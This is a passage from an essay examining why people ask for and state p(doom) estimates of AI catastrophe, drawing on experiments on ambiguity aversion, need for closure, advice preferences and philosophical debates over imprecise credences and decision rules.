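People in Ellsberg's puzzles see the known and unknown odds side by side. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argued that this comparison produces the aversion by reminding people how little they know about one of the bets. In their studies, the aversion seemed to disappear when each person judged only one bet. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) reports that the gap between the prices people put on bets with known and unknown odds shrank when they judged the bets separately, but did not vanish. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, tested 93 people on events of varying likelihood and found no support for the comparison theory. Comparison probably strengthens the aversion, but it is uncertain how large the aversion is when people judge a single bet.

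This matters for p(doom), because people seldom have to choose between AI and a gamble with known odds. A reader who considers AI risk alone may not mind the unknown odds until somebody mentions a known risk beside it, as Hinton did with his bus. Fox and Tversky also cite an earlier finding that people who feel especially competent in a subject prefer betting on their own vague beliefs to betting on chance. If that holds for AI researchers, ambiguity aversion poorly explains why they state numbers, though it might still explain why the public asks for them.

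People's preference for known odds also depends on how likely the event is and whether it is a gain or a loss. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used bets on stock indices instead of urns. People preferred known odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, but unknown odds for unlikely gains and likely losses. One possible explanation is that vague odds leave room for hope when the known odds are bad, and for worry when they are good.

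A small chance of catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so on this pattern people should prefer to know the odds. The evidence for that is fairly weak. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 people a choice between bags of coloured chips with known and unknown contents. Each person chose a winning or losing colour before hearing the rules, so that nobody could suspect the experimenters of rigging the bag. When people had about a 50% chance of winning €20, 61% chose the known bag, much as Ellsberg would expect, but when they had about a 10% chance of losing €20, 63% chose the unknown bag.

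However, the first choice had no option for indifference, and two thirds of the people facing the small loss were nearly indifferent. Only 25 had a clear preference, and 18 of them chose the known bag. In a second task, the typical member of this minority treated the unknown bag as equivalent to a known 15% chance of losing. The expected aversion did appear, but in so few people that the estimate could easily be off. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), has a milder title that fits the results better.

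Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, studied probabilities closer to those that forecasters give for AI catastrophe. They filled a bag with tickets numbered between 1 and 200, without revealing how many tickets there were or which numbers they carried. The 99 students considered events covering one to six of the numbers, or 0.5% to 3% if every number was equally likely. This range nearly covers the final medians of 0.38% and 3% from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half the students could win €300 and the other half could lose €300 that the experimenters had already put on their desks, though only one randomly chosen decision could count.

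For each event, the experimenters looked for the known chance that a student would treat as equivalent. Most students gave unlikely events more weight than their share of the numbers justified, and more weight separately than together. In the group facing losses, the known chances equivalent to one number and to three other numbers typically added up to 0.75 percentage points more than the chance equivalent to all four. By a simple count, the chance for all four should have been 2%. The excess was smaller for gains. About a third of students were close to neutral, and no group ignored rare events.

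These students gave unlikely losses extra weight but showed only weak ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense, which means disliking the unknown bag whichever way one bets. This may be because vague odds make likelihoods harder to tell apart, so that 0.5% and 3% seem much the same. A person with that difficulty may overrate a small danger without wanting to know its odds.

The prediction also reverses as a loss becomes more likely. With about a 50% chance of losing, 11 of the 17 people in the Kocher experiment who had a clear preference chose the unknown bag. This suggests that someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% should, if anything, prefer to leave the odds vague. Yet Yampolskiy readily gives a probability of 99.99%. If ambiguity aversion creates a demand for numbers, the demand should come mainly from people who think the risk is small. Even for them, the risk of losing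 €300 is a very poor proxy for the risk of extinction.

### Policymakers and disagreeing experts

Most experiments on ambiguity use students, but the people who will act on AI risk are officials. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested Ellsberg's puzzle on 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015, interviewing each for about 15 minutes. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from campaign groups and research. A correct bet was worth €50, but the researchers paid only about one person in 50, picked at random.

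All participants could choose whether to bet on red or black, and they compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three others. The first held 100 balls in an unknown mixture; 57.5% preferred the known urn, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown one. In the second, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all black, which still gives a 50% chance of winning on either colour. About half were indifferent between this urn and the known one, as they should be given the equal odds.

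The coin-toss urn tested whether people avoid unknown odds because they are bad at combining probabilities. Of the 58 policymakers who were not indifferent between the known and unknown urns, 24 treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the known one, which shows they could combine the probabilities correctly. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion need not come from bad arithmetic. The evidence is weaker for the negotiators, since only seven of the 30 who were not indifferent passed the same check. In a similar experiment with 189 Italian university students, 70% preferred the known urn, so the policymakers were, if anything, less averse to ambiguity than the students.

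In the last urn, even the number of balls was unknown, but two experts with excellent records had assessed it. One said every ball was red, and the other said every ball was black. Of the policymakers, 51% preferred the known urn.

That urn is a closer match for the AI debate than Ellsberg's, because the public mostly hears from people who state definite and incompatible figures. One expert might say that a chance is between 10% and 50%, or one expert might say 10% and another 50%. A person who gives the experts equal credit would end up with about the same average in both cases. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), an experimental study of how people combine what others tell them, distinguishes the two cases. The psychologist Michael Smithson called the tendency to prefer the first case "conflict aversion". Conflicting precise estimates can damage trust in a way that a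 shared vague estimate doesn't, because at least one of the experts must be badly wrong.

The Paris experiment cannot show whether policymakers are averse to conflict in this sense, because none of its urns came with a single expert who gave a vague assessment. But 41 people avoided the urn with two contradictory experts, nearly as many as the 46 who avoided the unknown urn with no expert, and 34 avoided both. Two precise assessments did little to reassure them. If conflict aversion is real, a newspaper that prints Hinton's 10% to 20% beside Yampolskiy's 99.99% and an AI program's 0.5% may leave readers more uneasy than one that says nobody knows.

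### From the urn to a percentage

Suppose now that a strict maxmin person will *lose* $100 if the ball is black. They treat the chance of black as 2/3 and would pay up to $67 to escape the bet. Then someone who has never looked inside the urn tells them the chance is exactly 1/3. If they believe this, they will now pay no more than $33, half as much as before, even though they know no more about the urn.

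A p(doom) could do the same. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and who plans for 20%, would halve their efforts if they accepted a figure of 10%. This is the strongest argument that numbers mislead by relieving the discomfort of unknown odds, but it only works if the figure is lower than the person's worst case. Someone who acts on their best guess of 1% would take the danger ten times as seriously after accepting the same 10%.

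It also relies on the person believing the announcement. If they know that the speaker has not looked inside the urn, every mixture of black and yellow is still possible and the worst case is still 2/3. In either model, ambiguity-averse people who recognise an empty number should therefore pay nothing for it. Under Ellsberg's rule, an empty number has an effect only if it raises the person's confidence in the best guess, as drawing some balls from the urn would. People who would pay for an empty number are mistaking a guess for evidence, and ambiguity aversion determines only how much they would pay.

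Most of the people in Ellsberg's paper could see that one in three was a reasonable guess for black, but they still didn't want to bet on it. Ellsberg imagines such a person looking at their own best estimate and asking "How much does that tell me?" He adds that this estimate might change almost hourly with the person's mood, while the worst case seems much more solid. Someone who thinks like this would ask the same question about Hubinger's or Amodei's estimates. The critics' argument depends on readers who dislike unknown odds but don't notice when a percentage hides them.

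None of the experiments described here tests whether people will pay for a number that carries no information. The two experts in Paris gave definite assessments, but they contradicted each other and the organisers vouched for both of them. A direct test would offer people a bet on an urn of unknown contents and sell them an estimate of their chance of winning, made by someone who had not looked inside. Half of the buyers would learn before paying that the estimator had not looked. If those buyers still paid, and paid more than they would for a useless remark in words, that would be good evidence that people value a number for its own sake.

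It is also uncertain whether less ambiguity leads people to take fewer precautions. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members together contribute enough, and both the chance of success and the effort required are uncertain. Preventing a catastrophe is often like this. Maxmin players, who judge each choice by the worst odds they consider possible, should contribute more when the odds are unknown than when they are known. On average, the ambiguity made no difference to contributions. This is evidence against a large effect, though a game played for money can't rule one out in AI policy.

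Even a solid finding that people prefer known odds would not show that unknown odds make them uncomfortable. Savage's method infers beliefs from choices and does not measure feelings. Among Ellsberg's respondents, the economist Jacob Marschak broke Savage's axioms cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, tended to break them and feel guilty. People can also prefer known odds for reasons that have little to do with unease. They may suspect that the urn is rigged, think it prudent to avoid a bad worst case, or not want to look ignorant beside someone who knows more. *Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015), a survey of the experiments, found mixed results on the psychological mechanisms and on whether attitudes in the laboratory predict behaviour outside it.

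*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* offers the model most closely connected to discomfort. It treats uncertainty as a set of specific unanswered questions that hold a person's attention. Betting makes the questions matter more. People avoid risk and ambiguity when the questions are unpleasant to think about, and may seek them out when the questions are enjoyable to think about. If this is right, someone troubled by the thought of an AI catastrophe can feel better by thinking about something else, as Gowers says he did for a while, which is easier than asking for a probability.

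Liking known odds also differs from wanting the matter settled. Someone who bets on red knows the exact chance of winning but not which ball will come out. Known odds leave the question open, so they should do little for a person with a high need for closure.

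## Do people ask for a number in order to settle the question?

Knowing the odds of a catastrophe doesn't tell people whether it will happen, but those who ask for someone's p(doom) rarely expect to find that out. They may only want to know how worried to be, and "10%" fully answers that question. The critics are right about the motive, though, only if people ask mainly because they dislike not having an answer.

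### Seizing and freezing

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) defines the need for closure as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, and calls it "nonspecific" because any definite answer satisfies it. The need is stronger in some people than in others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. Urgency, the wish to reach an answer as soon as possible, makes people seize on early information. Permanence, the wish to keep that answer, makes them freeze on it and discount later information.

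In 1993 Arie Kruglanski, Donna Webster and Adena Klem had pairs of people discuss a legal case, some of them with background noise that made thinking harder and so raised the need for closure. The noise made people without an opinion easier to persuade and people who already had one harder to persuade. If the same holds for AI risk, a newcomer who wants closure will adopt the first p(doom) they hear and resist the next. Someone who hears Hinton's 10% to 20% first will find the superforecasters' 0.38% complacent, and someone who hears them in the opposite order will find Hinton alarmist.

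Psychologists measure the trait with a questionnaire. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes the 15-item version by Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and their score is the average. Some statements fit the critics' idea well, such as "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways". Others are about enjoying routine and an orderly life, so a person can score fairly high without minding open questions much. Only one statement mentions relief, "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved", and it is about making one's own decision rather than hearing someone else's estimate.

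Intolerance of uncertainty is a separate trait from ambiguity aversion. *Further Clarifying Prospective and Inhibitory Intolerance of Uncertainty* (Hong and Lee, 2015) describes it as a tendency to react badly to uncertain events, whatever their probability. It combines a desire for predictability with a kind of paralysis when the future is unclear. People with this trait should get little comfort from a p(doom), because the disaster can still happen at 10% or at 0.4%. Ambiguity-averse people would be content with 10% if it were as reliable as the odds in roulette.

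The traits overlap but are not interchangeable. Webster and Kruglanski, who introduced the original need for closure questionnaire in 1994, found that it correlated only modestly with older measures such as dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity. In *Intolerance of uncertainty*, Berenbaum, Bredemeier and Thompson (2008) gave 239 students questionnaires on both need for closure and intolerance of uncertainty, and found that intolerance of uncertainty had several components, including a desire for predictability, paralysis and distress. White (2021) found that need for closure was associated with distress among American college students during the COVID-19 pandemic, when answers were scarce. Ambiguity aversion is harder to compare with either trait because economists measure it with bets rather than questionnaires.

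The subject of AI catastrophe may itself raise the need for closure. *Motivated closed-mindedness mediates the effect of threat on political conservatism* starts from the hypothesis that people under threat cut short open-ended searches for information. If that is right, a frightening article about AI could make even a patient reader want a quick answer, though "it's all hype" would satisfy that want as well as a number would.

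### Certain and uncertain advice

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". If he was right, we would expect people to prefer a definite prediction to a probability.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, sports fans predicted basketball or baseball games on the day of play and could earn money for being right. They all received good advice based on betting markets, but the wording varied. One adviser might say that the Chicago Cubs would win, and another that they had a 57% chance of winning. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but".

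People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not think less of uncertain advice, except when the advice was that a team would "probably" win. They rated that below a certain prediction, and rated "a 57% chance" above one. In the last two studies people chose between two advisers. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, reports that in one comparison 82.4% chose the second adviser when that adviser gave an approximate chance and the first gave a certain prediction. When the advisers swapped roles, 16.2% chose the second.

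*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) examines what people do with the advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people made their own forecasts of sports scores, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In all but one study, people who saw the range followed the advice at least slightly more. The paper also reviews contrary evidence, including experiments in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates.

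These results are evidence against a general craving for closure. Most people preferred "57%" to "The Cubs will win," even though only the second settles the question. They disliked advisers who seemed unsure, but a percentage lets a speaker admit uncertainty without seeming unsure. People who want an audience therefore have a good reason to state a p(doom), even if nobody is looking for relief from uncertainty.

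But sports fans know that games are unpredictable and that they will have the result the same day, whereas someone worried about AI may have to live with the question for decades. One laboratory study also found that the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher, so people may most like percentages that nearly settle the question. Some listeners may think a 10% chance of doom does this too, since it implies a 90% chance of no doom.

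### The pull of a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found that people gave extra weight to information presented as numbers, a tendency it calls "quantification fixation". In 21 experiments, over 23,000 participants chose between two options that were each better in one respect. The researchers randomly decided which respect to show as a number and which to show in words or pictures.

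In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel with a middling rating and an expensive one with a top rating. When the rating was a number and the price was a row of dollar signs, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the formats were reversed. The effect size, Cohen's h, was 0.38, between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). It was 0.62 when a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans chose which of two environmental charities would receive a real dollar.

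Another experiment shows that dislike of vague words alone doesn't explain this. Two thousand people imagined promoting one of two engineers, one more likely to rise through the company and the other more likely to stay. The instructions defined each verbal label exactly, such as "almost certain" for 95%. The share who chose the engineer more likely to rise was as follows.

| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer likelier to rise |
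|---|---|
| Only the chance of rising | 44.2% |
| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how easily people can compare numbers. When they replaced scores like 75/100 with equal but awkward ones like 51/68, the advantage of numbers disappeared. The advantage persisted when they replaced a single price with a range such as $25 to $45, so false precision was not the main cause. People who felt at ease with numbers were more susceptible, but skill with numbers made no difference. That would fit the habit of quoting a p(doom), which took hold first among programmers and forecasters.

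Katherine Milkman, a co-author, told the columnist Flam that the finding helps explain the move to put a number on everything. It may, but the participants received numbers without asking for them. The experiments show that people will probably give a p(doom) more weight than warnings in words, so anyone who wants others to take the danger seriously has a motive to supply one. The experiments do not show that anybody wants a p(doom) in order to stop thinking. The researchers asked how comfortable people felt with the numerical information, but that measures comfort in using a number, not relief that a question is settled.

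### Numbers as protection

An official may need a number even if the open question doesn't trouble them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood projects to exceed the costs, and the Corps then had to defend its calculations against railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. Porter finds that its methods became more uniform under this pressure. French state engineers also used calculations, but their elite standing let them keep far more discretion. British actuaries similarly told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace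 an experienced actuary's judgement of whether an insurer was sound.

Porter's account also applies at the local level. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* is by an economist who makes population projections for councils. Council planners know the projections are uncertain, but they usually look for one total for each year, partly because the uncertainty is hard to explain to elected politicians.

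P(doom) would give an official weaker protection than the Corps got from its calculations. Opponents could check the Corps's assumptions and redo the arithmetic, but they cannot do that with Hubinger's "more than 10%". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government that restricted the open release of AI models would owe an explanation to the companies and people who lost by it. A bare percentage would not explain the decision. Still, an official can cite a famous scientist's figure and leave the scientist to defend it, much as a company can cite its consultants.

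### Other reasons to ask

A p(doom) can show which group someone belongs to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for two decades, says he spent most of that time asking people to stop trading "AI timelines" at parties, meaning their guesses about when powerful AI will arrive. In a thread reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that p(doom) took over the same psychological role and now works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". One reply adds that people with a high number often say it's right to ignore people with a low one, and vice versa. Levin's *The doom scale* describes "So what's your p-doom?" as an opening line at San Francisco house parties. People don't usually open a conversation with a question meant to end it, so this use is some evidence against the idea that people ask for a number to settle the question.

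Journalists can also want a number for a headline, even if they feel relaxed about AI. That is probably why one headline turned Christiano's hedged comparison into "about 10%". The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying that he was not very confident in it and that the habit of asking for quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are.

People also ask because they want to know where they disagree. Several replies to Yudkowsky defend numbers on this ground, since different listeners interpret words like "probably" and "very unlikely" differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* starts from the gap between Yampolskiy's near certainty and the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that the probability is effectively zero, and uses a survey to investigate what drives it.

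Finally, some people have a decision to make. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review of research on uncertainty, assumes that people dislike uncertainty at least when they must make a choice. The economist Joshua Miller makes a similar distinction in the blog post *Is there any scientific evidence that humans don’t like uncertainty?* (2020). He points out that people hate spoilers and seek out suspense, and that uncertainty can be convenient when they would rather not know. But he prefers to know the consequences when he has a decision to make.

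A single p(doom) is poorly suited to making decisions because, as Yudkowsky objects, a person deciding what to do needs the chance of doom under each course of action. Someone who works on preventing an AI takeover replied that they constantly think in such terms, for example about the risk if a leading company has a three-year lead. If decisions drove most of the demand for p(doom), people would mostly ask what the risk would be with and without some policy, but the usual question includes no such condition. Yudkowsky proposes asking instead which minimum policy would prevent extinction. Several readers found that question unclear, and the reposter, who likes it, admits that it is noticeably harder to answer, so p(doom) may be popular partly because it is easier.

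### The comfort of vague words

People who want to avoid discomfort would often do better with words than with a number. At a June 2026 conference, Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, which lets forecasters avoid being pinned down (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). High-status forecasters have very little incentive to give explicit numbers. "The best they can do is tie", he said, and more often they risk losing status by being wrong.

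The best forecasters seem comfortable leaving a question open, which is strong evidence against the idea that experts state numbers to make themselves comfortable. Superforecasters commit to specific numbers but revise them as evidence comes in, whereas someone who wanted the question settled would keep the first answer. In the research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock sorted political experts by thinking style, partly using statements from a questionnaire that measures need for closure, and the more closed-minded experts made worse forecasts.

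But Tetlock's argument assumes that somebody will eventually check the number, and nobody can check most p(doom)s. If humanity survives to 2036, someone who said 10% will hardly look wrong, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. An expert who gives a p(doom) can look as brave and precise as a forecaster with a track record, at much less risk. Some risk remains. People mocked Hubinger's figure, and Yudkowsky says that forcing intuitions into this form "may do violence to your own mind".

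"Nobody can know" can also close a question. It is definite, news is unlikely to overturn it, and it gives people a reason to stop reading, so it fits the description of closure better than "10%" does. Flat denial and near certainty also fit it well. If need for closure drove people's answers, those who score highest on it should cluster at zero, nearly 100% and "nobody can know", while people who can tolerate an open question should give the figures in between. That pattern would undermine the critics' account of people who state numbers, but not of people who only hear them, since a reader who adopts Hinton's 10% may never think about AI again.

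### What would tell the motives apart

Closure and its rivals predict different behaviour, mostly after the person has received the number.

| Why someone asks | What would satisfy them | What they would do next |
|---|---|---|
| To settle the question | any definite answer, even an empty one | stop asking, and resist later evidence |
| To place someone in a group | a number typical of one camp | treat the speaker as friend or opponent |
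| To write a headline | a striking number from a famous person | publish it, probably without its conditions |
| To compare views | several people's numbers for the same event | ask why they differ |
| To make a decision | the risk under each option | choose, and ask again if the evidence changes |
| To defend a decision | a number from an authority others accept | cite it when challenged |

An experiment by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues already bears on the first row. National security officials were more willing to gather further information after reading probabilities as numbers than after reading them as words, which is the opposite of freezing.

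No published study appears to have measured whether giving or hearing a p(doom) eases anyone's discomfort. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups of 48 American adults, most of whom found a range for their risk of colon cancer, such as 5% to 13%, more worrying than a single figure of 9%. Others felt the reverse or did not care. In a later experiment, a range given in text raised worry compared with a single figure, while a range drawn as a bar graph lowered it. If a single number does soothe people, the effect depends on the person and on how the range is presented. These studies also measured worry about getting cancer, not discomfort at not knowing the odds, so the range may have worried people simply because it included 13%.

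*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the nearest study of p(doom) itself. Kestin and Soares gave people the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Confidence also rose, and tended to rise most in people whose estimates rose most.

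This pattern would appear whether newcomers seized on the first serious account they heard or learned something from a good argument. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no questions about how participants felt and no follow-up. Even if their discomfort about not knowing eased, people who left believing that extinction is more likely than not are unlikely to have escaped fear.

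A proper test would begin with people who have no settled view and measure how much the open question bothers them. Each person would then receive a considered estimate with reasons, a number openly described as invented, a warning without a number, or a statement that nobody can know. The experimenters would measure discomfort again, then offer everyone a free article with new evidence and record who reads it. Playing background noise in half the sessions, to increase people's need for closure, would show whether that need strengthens the effect. If the invented number reduced discomfort as much as the considered one, and both groups then read the article less often than people who got the warning, the results would support the mechanism the critics propose. If people told that nobody can know reacted the same way, the problem would be closure in general, and removing the percentages would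 not solve it.

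## Must a rational person have one exact probability?

When Hinton says 10% to 20%, he might have an exact credence but give the public a range, or he might have only the range. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could have only a range. If every clear thinker has an exact credence about AI catastrophe, people who state one figure are at least trying to report something real. If not, even a sincere and careful person may have to invent a figure when asked for one.

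### The case for exact numbers

The oldest argument for exact credences is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, linked a person's credence in an event to the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket worth £1 if the event happens. Suppose someone's price is 20p for a ticket on catastrophe and 85p for a ticket on no catastrophe. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets collects £1.05 and pays out £1, whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. People can avoid every Dutch book only if their prices obey the rules of probability, which here require the two prices to add up to £1.

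The argument assumes that people have one price at which they would both buy and sell. But a currency exchange buys at one price and sells at a higher one. Someone could likewise buy the catastrophe ticket at 0.1p or less, sell it at 25p or more, and refuse to trade in between, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a pair of prices is weak evidence of what someone believes, because the person may be holding out for a bargain. That is a fair objection to inferring beliefs from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the person has a single underlying price.

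Savage's theorem has a similar weakness. Ellsberg's urn casts doubt on Savage's second axiom, but the first is disputable too. It requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The philosopher Mark Kaplan pointed out that people can also be undecided. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent person will now choose it, while an undecided person may stay undecided.

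Anthony DiGiovanni applies this test to AI policy in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), a defence of imprecise beliefs. He describes someone trying to work out whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. A pause might give safety researchers time, but it might also hold back only the careful developers. After much thought, the person can't say which effect is likelier. An open letter for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and the person gives such letters a little weight. Someone who had thought the two effects exactly equally likely should now lean towards the pause. DiGiovanni thinks this person need not, because after such slight evidence they still have no idea which effect is likelier.

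Much of Savage's theorem still holds without the first axiom. A person who obeys the others acts like someone with a set of probabilities, who prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of them. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a result of this kind in 1995. So the other axioms don't require a person to have one exact probability unless we also require them to be able to compare every pair of options.

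### When the evidence is thin

Elga (2010) argues for exact probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but he also gives a memorable example in favor of imprecise ones. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Figures of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary, because you have no statistics about such people and no symmetry to reason from, as you would with the two sides of a coin.

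Elga quotes several philosophers who think that no single figure would be right. Isaac Levi wrote that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Peter Walley, a statistician, considered lack of evidence the most important source of imprecision. On their view, even an agent with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54% if it had only the three objects to go on. Miriam Schoenfield argues instead that evidence always supports an exact credence, and that people are permitted to be vague only because they can't work it out.

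Levi distinguished people who have an exact credence but can't find it by introspection from people who have no exact credence. Both might say "around 10%, I suppose" when asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. Only people with an exact credence could give a better answer through more self-knowledge, without new evidence.

Joyce's main argument uses Keynes's idea of the weight of evidence. Suppose you have watched one coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and have never seen a second coin tossed, though you know it may be biased. If you had to give an exact credence that the next toss will be heads, you would probably say 50% for both coins. Joyce would assign exactly 50% to the tested coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% to the untested one.

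Defenders of exact credences reply that the two 50% credences differ in how much new evidence would change them. If you start out thinking every bias equally likely, one head raises your credence that the untested coin will land heads next to 67%, while one more head on the tested coin raises the same credence to about 50.5%. So someone with exact credences can still represent the weight of evidence. However, this does not justify preferring to bet on the tested coin today, when both credences are 50%, and many people think that preference is sensible.

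An exact credence also forces people to take sides. If they value a bet at e, they value the opposite bet at −e, so they must find at least one of the two acceptable, even if they would rather decline both. They could spread their confidence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how they describe them. Suppose you know only that some AI breakthrough is between 1 and 100 years away. If you spread your confidence evenly over the years, the chance that it comes within ten years is 9%. If you spread it evenly over the possible speeds, measured as the fraction of the distance covered each year, the chance is 91%. Chandler raises this kind of problem for exact credences in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Williamson answers that the choice of description itself reflects some evidence, which is plausible when we know how a process works but much less so for AI.

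*For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* makes a different argument, based on modesty. It starts from Gordon Belot's finding that, for a class of problems that no method is likely to solve, people with exact credences must be certain in advance that they will reach the right answer. The problem does not apply as neatly to people with imprecise credences.

Many people need no such argument to accept imprecise probabilities. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find the answer silly. Clifton concludes that once we accept some imprecision, the only question left is how much each case warrants. A defender of exact credences can reply that the friend is silly to *state* all those digits, because nobody can know their own credence that precisely.

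### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's beliefs. Joyce compares it to a committee in which each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. In CSET's example of a half-hidden die, a star has a lower probability of one in six and an upper probability of four in six. CSET suggests that analysts report a similar pair, "belief" and "plausibility", for AI risks.

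Suppose a reader can't decide between the worried group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long argument about AI. The reader's credal set for catastrophe by 2100 might then have the sceptics' 0.1% as its lower probability and the worried group's 25% as its upper probability. Averaging the two estimates would give about 12.5%, which wouldn't show the conflict. Levi argued that one person can be as divided as a group, and that a single number can't represent either kind of division.

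Ranges can also come from exact numbers. Someone may be sure of a 60% chance that developers build AI capable of taking over, and a 50% chance that their methods of control fail, without knowing how the two are connected. Then the chance of both is between 10% and 50%. Multiplying to get 30% assumes the events are independent, which is unlikely, since very capable systems are presumably harder to control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analysts of catastrophic AI risk dispute both the scenarios and the main quantities in them, and usually convey this uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. A credal set can include the probabilities from several models at once.

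The committee's individual members matter as well as its lowest and highest probabilities. Every member agrees that extinction from AI by 2050 is no more likely than extinction from AI by 2100, but two overlapping ranges, one for each date, would not show that agreement. When evidence arrives, each member revises their own probability in the usual way, and the results form the new set.

### Three rules for acting on a range

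A person with an exact probability chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100, it is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. This rule doesn't settle the choice for an undecided reader whose probabilities range from 0.1% to 25%, because the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.1 units at the low end and 25 at the high end.

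Another option is a half-measure that costs 0.6 units and halves the chance of catastrophe. The table gives each option's expected cost, including the cost of the precaution.

| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 25 |
| Half-measure | 0.65 | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| Full precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for such cases. Three of them give different answers here.

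- **Gamma-maximin**, the worst-case rule that economists know as maxmin expected utility, picks the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. It chooses the full precaution, since 1 is less than 13.1 or 25.
- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, permits any option that at least one committee member ranks top. It permits doing nothing and taking the full precaution. It forbids the half-measure, because at every credence one of the other two is better. Levi added further conditions that depend on the person's values.
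- **Maximality**, which Walley discusses and DiGiovanni recommends as a starting point, forbids an option only if some single alternative is better according to every member. It permits all three. The half-measure beats the full precaution if the chance is below 0.8% and beats doing nothing if it is above 1.2%, so neither of them is always better.

The set alone therefore doesn't settle whether to take the full precaution. A person who follows gamma-maximin gets an answer only by deciding in advance to act on the highest probability of catastrophe in the set. Someone who follows either of the permissive rules still has to choose, and DiGiovanni suggests either choosing on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on the total consequences, or thinking harder about what a good decision would be.

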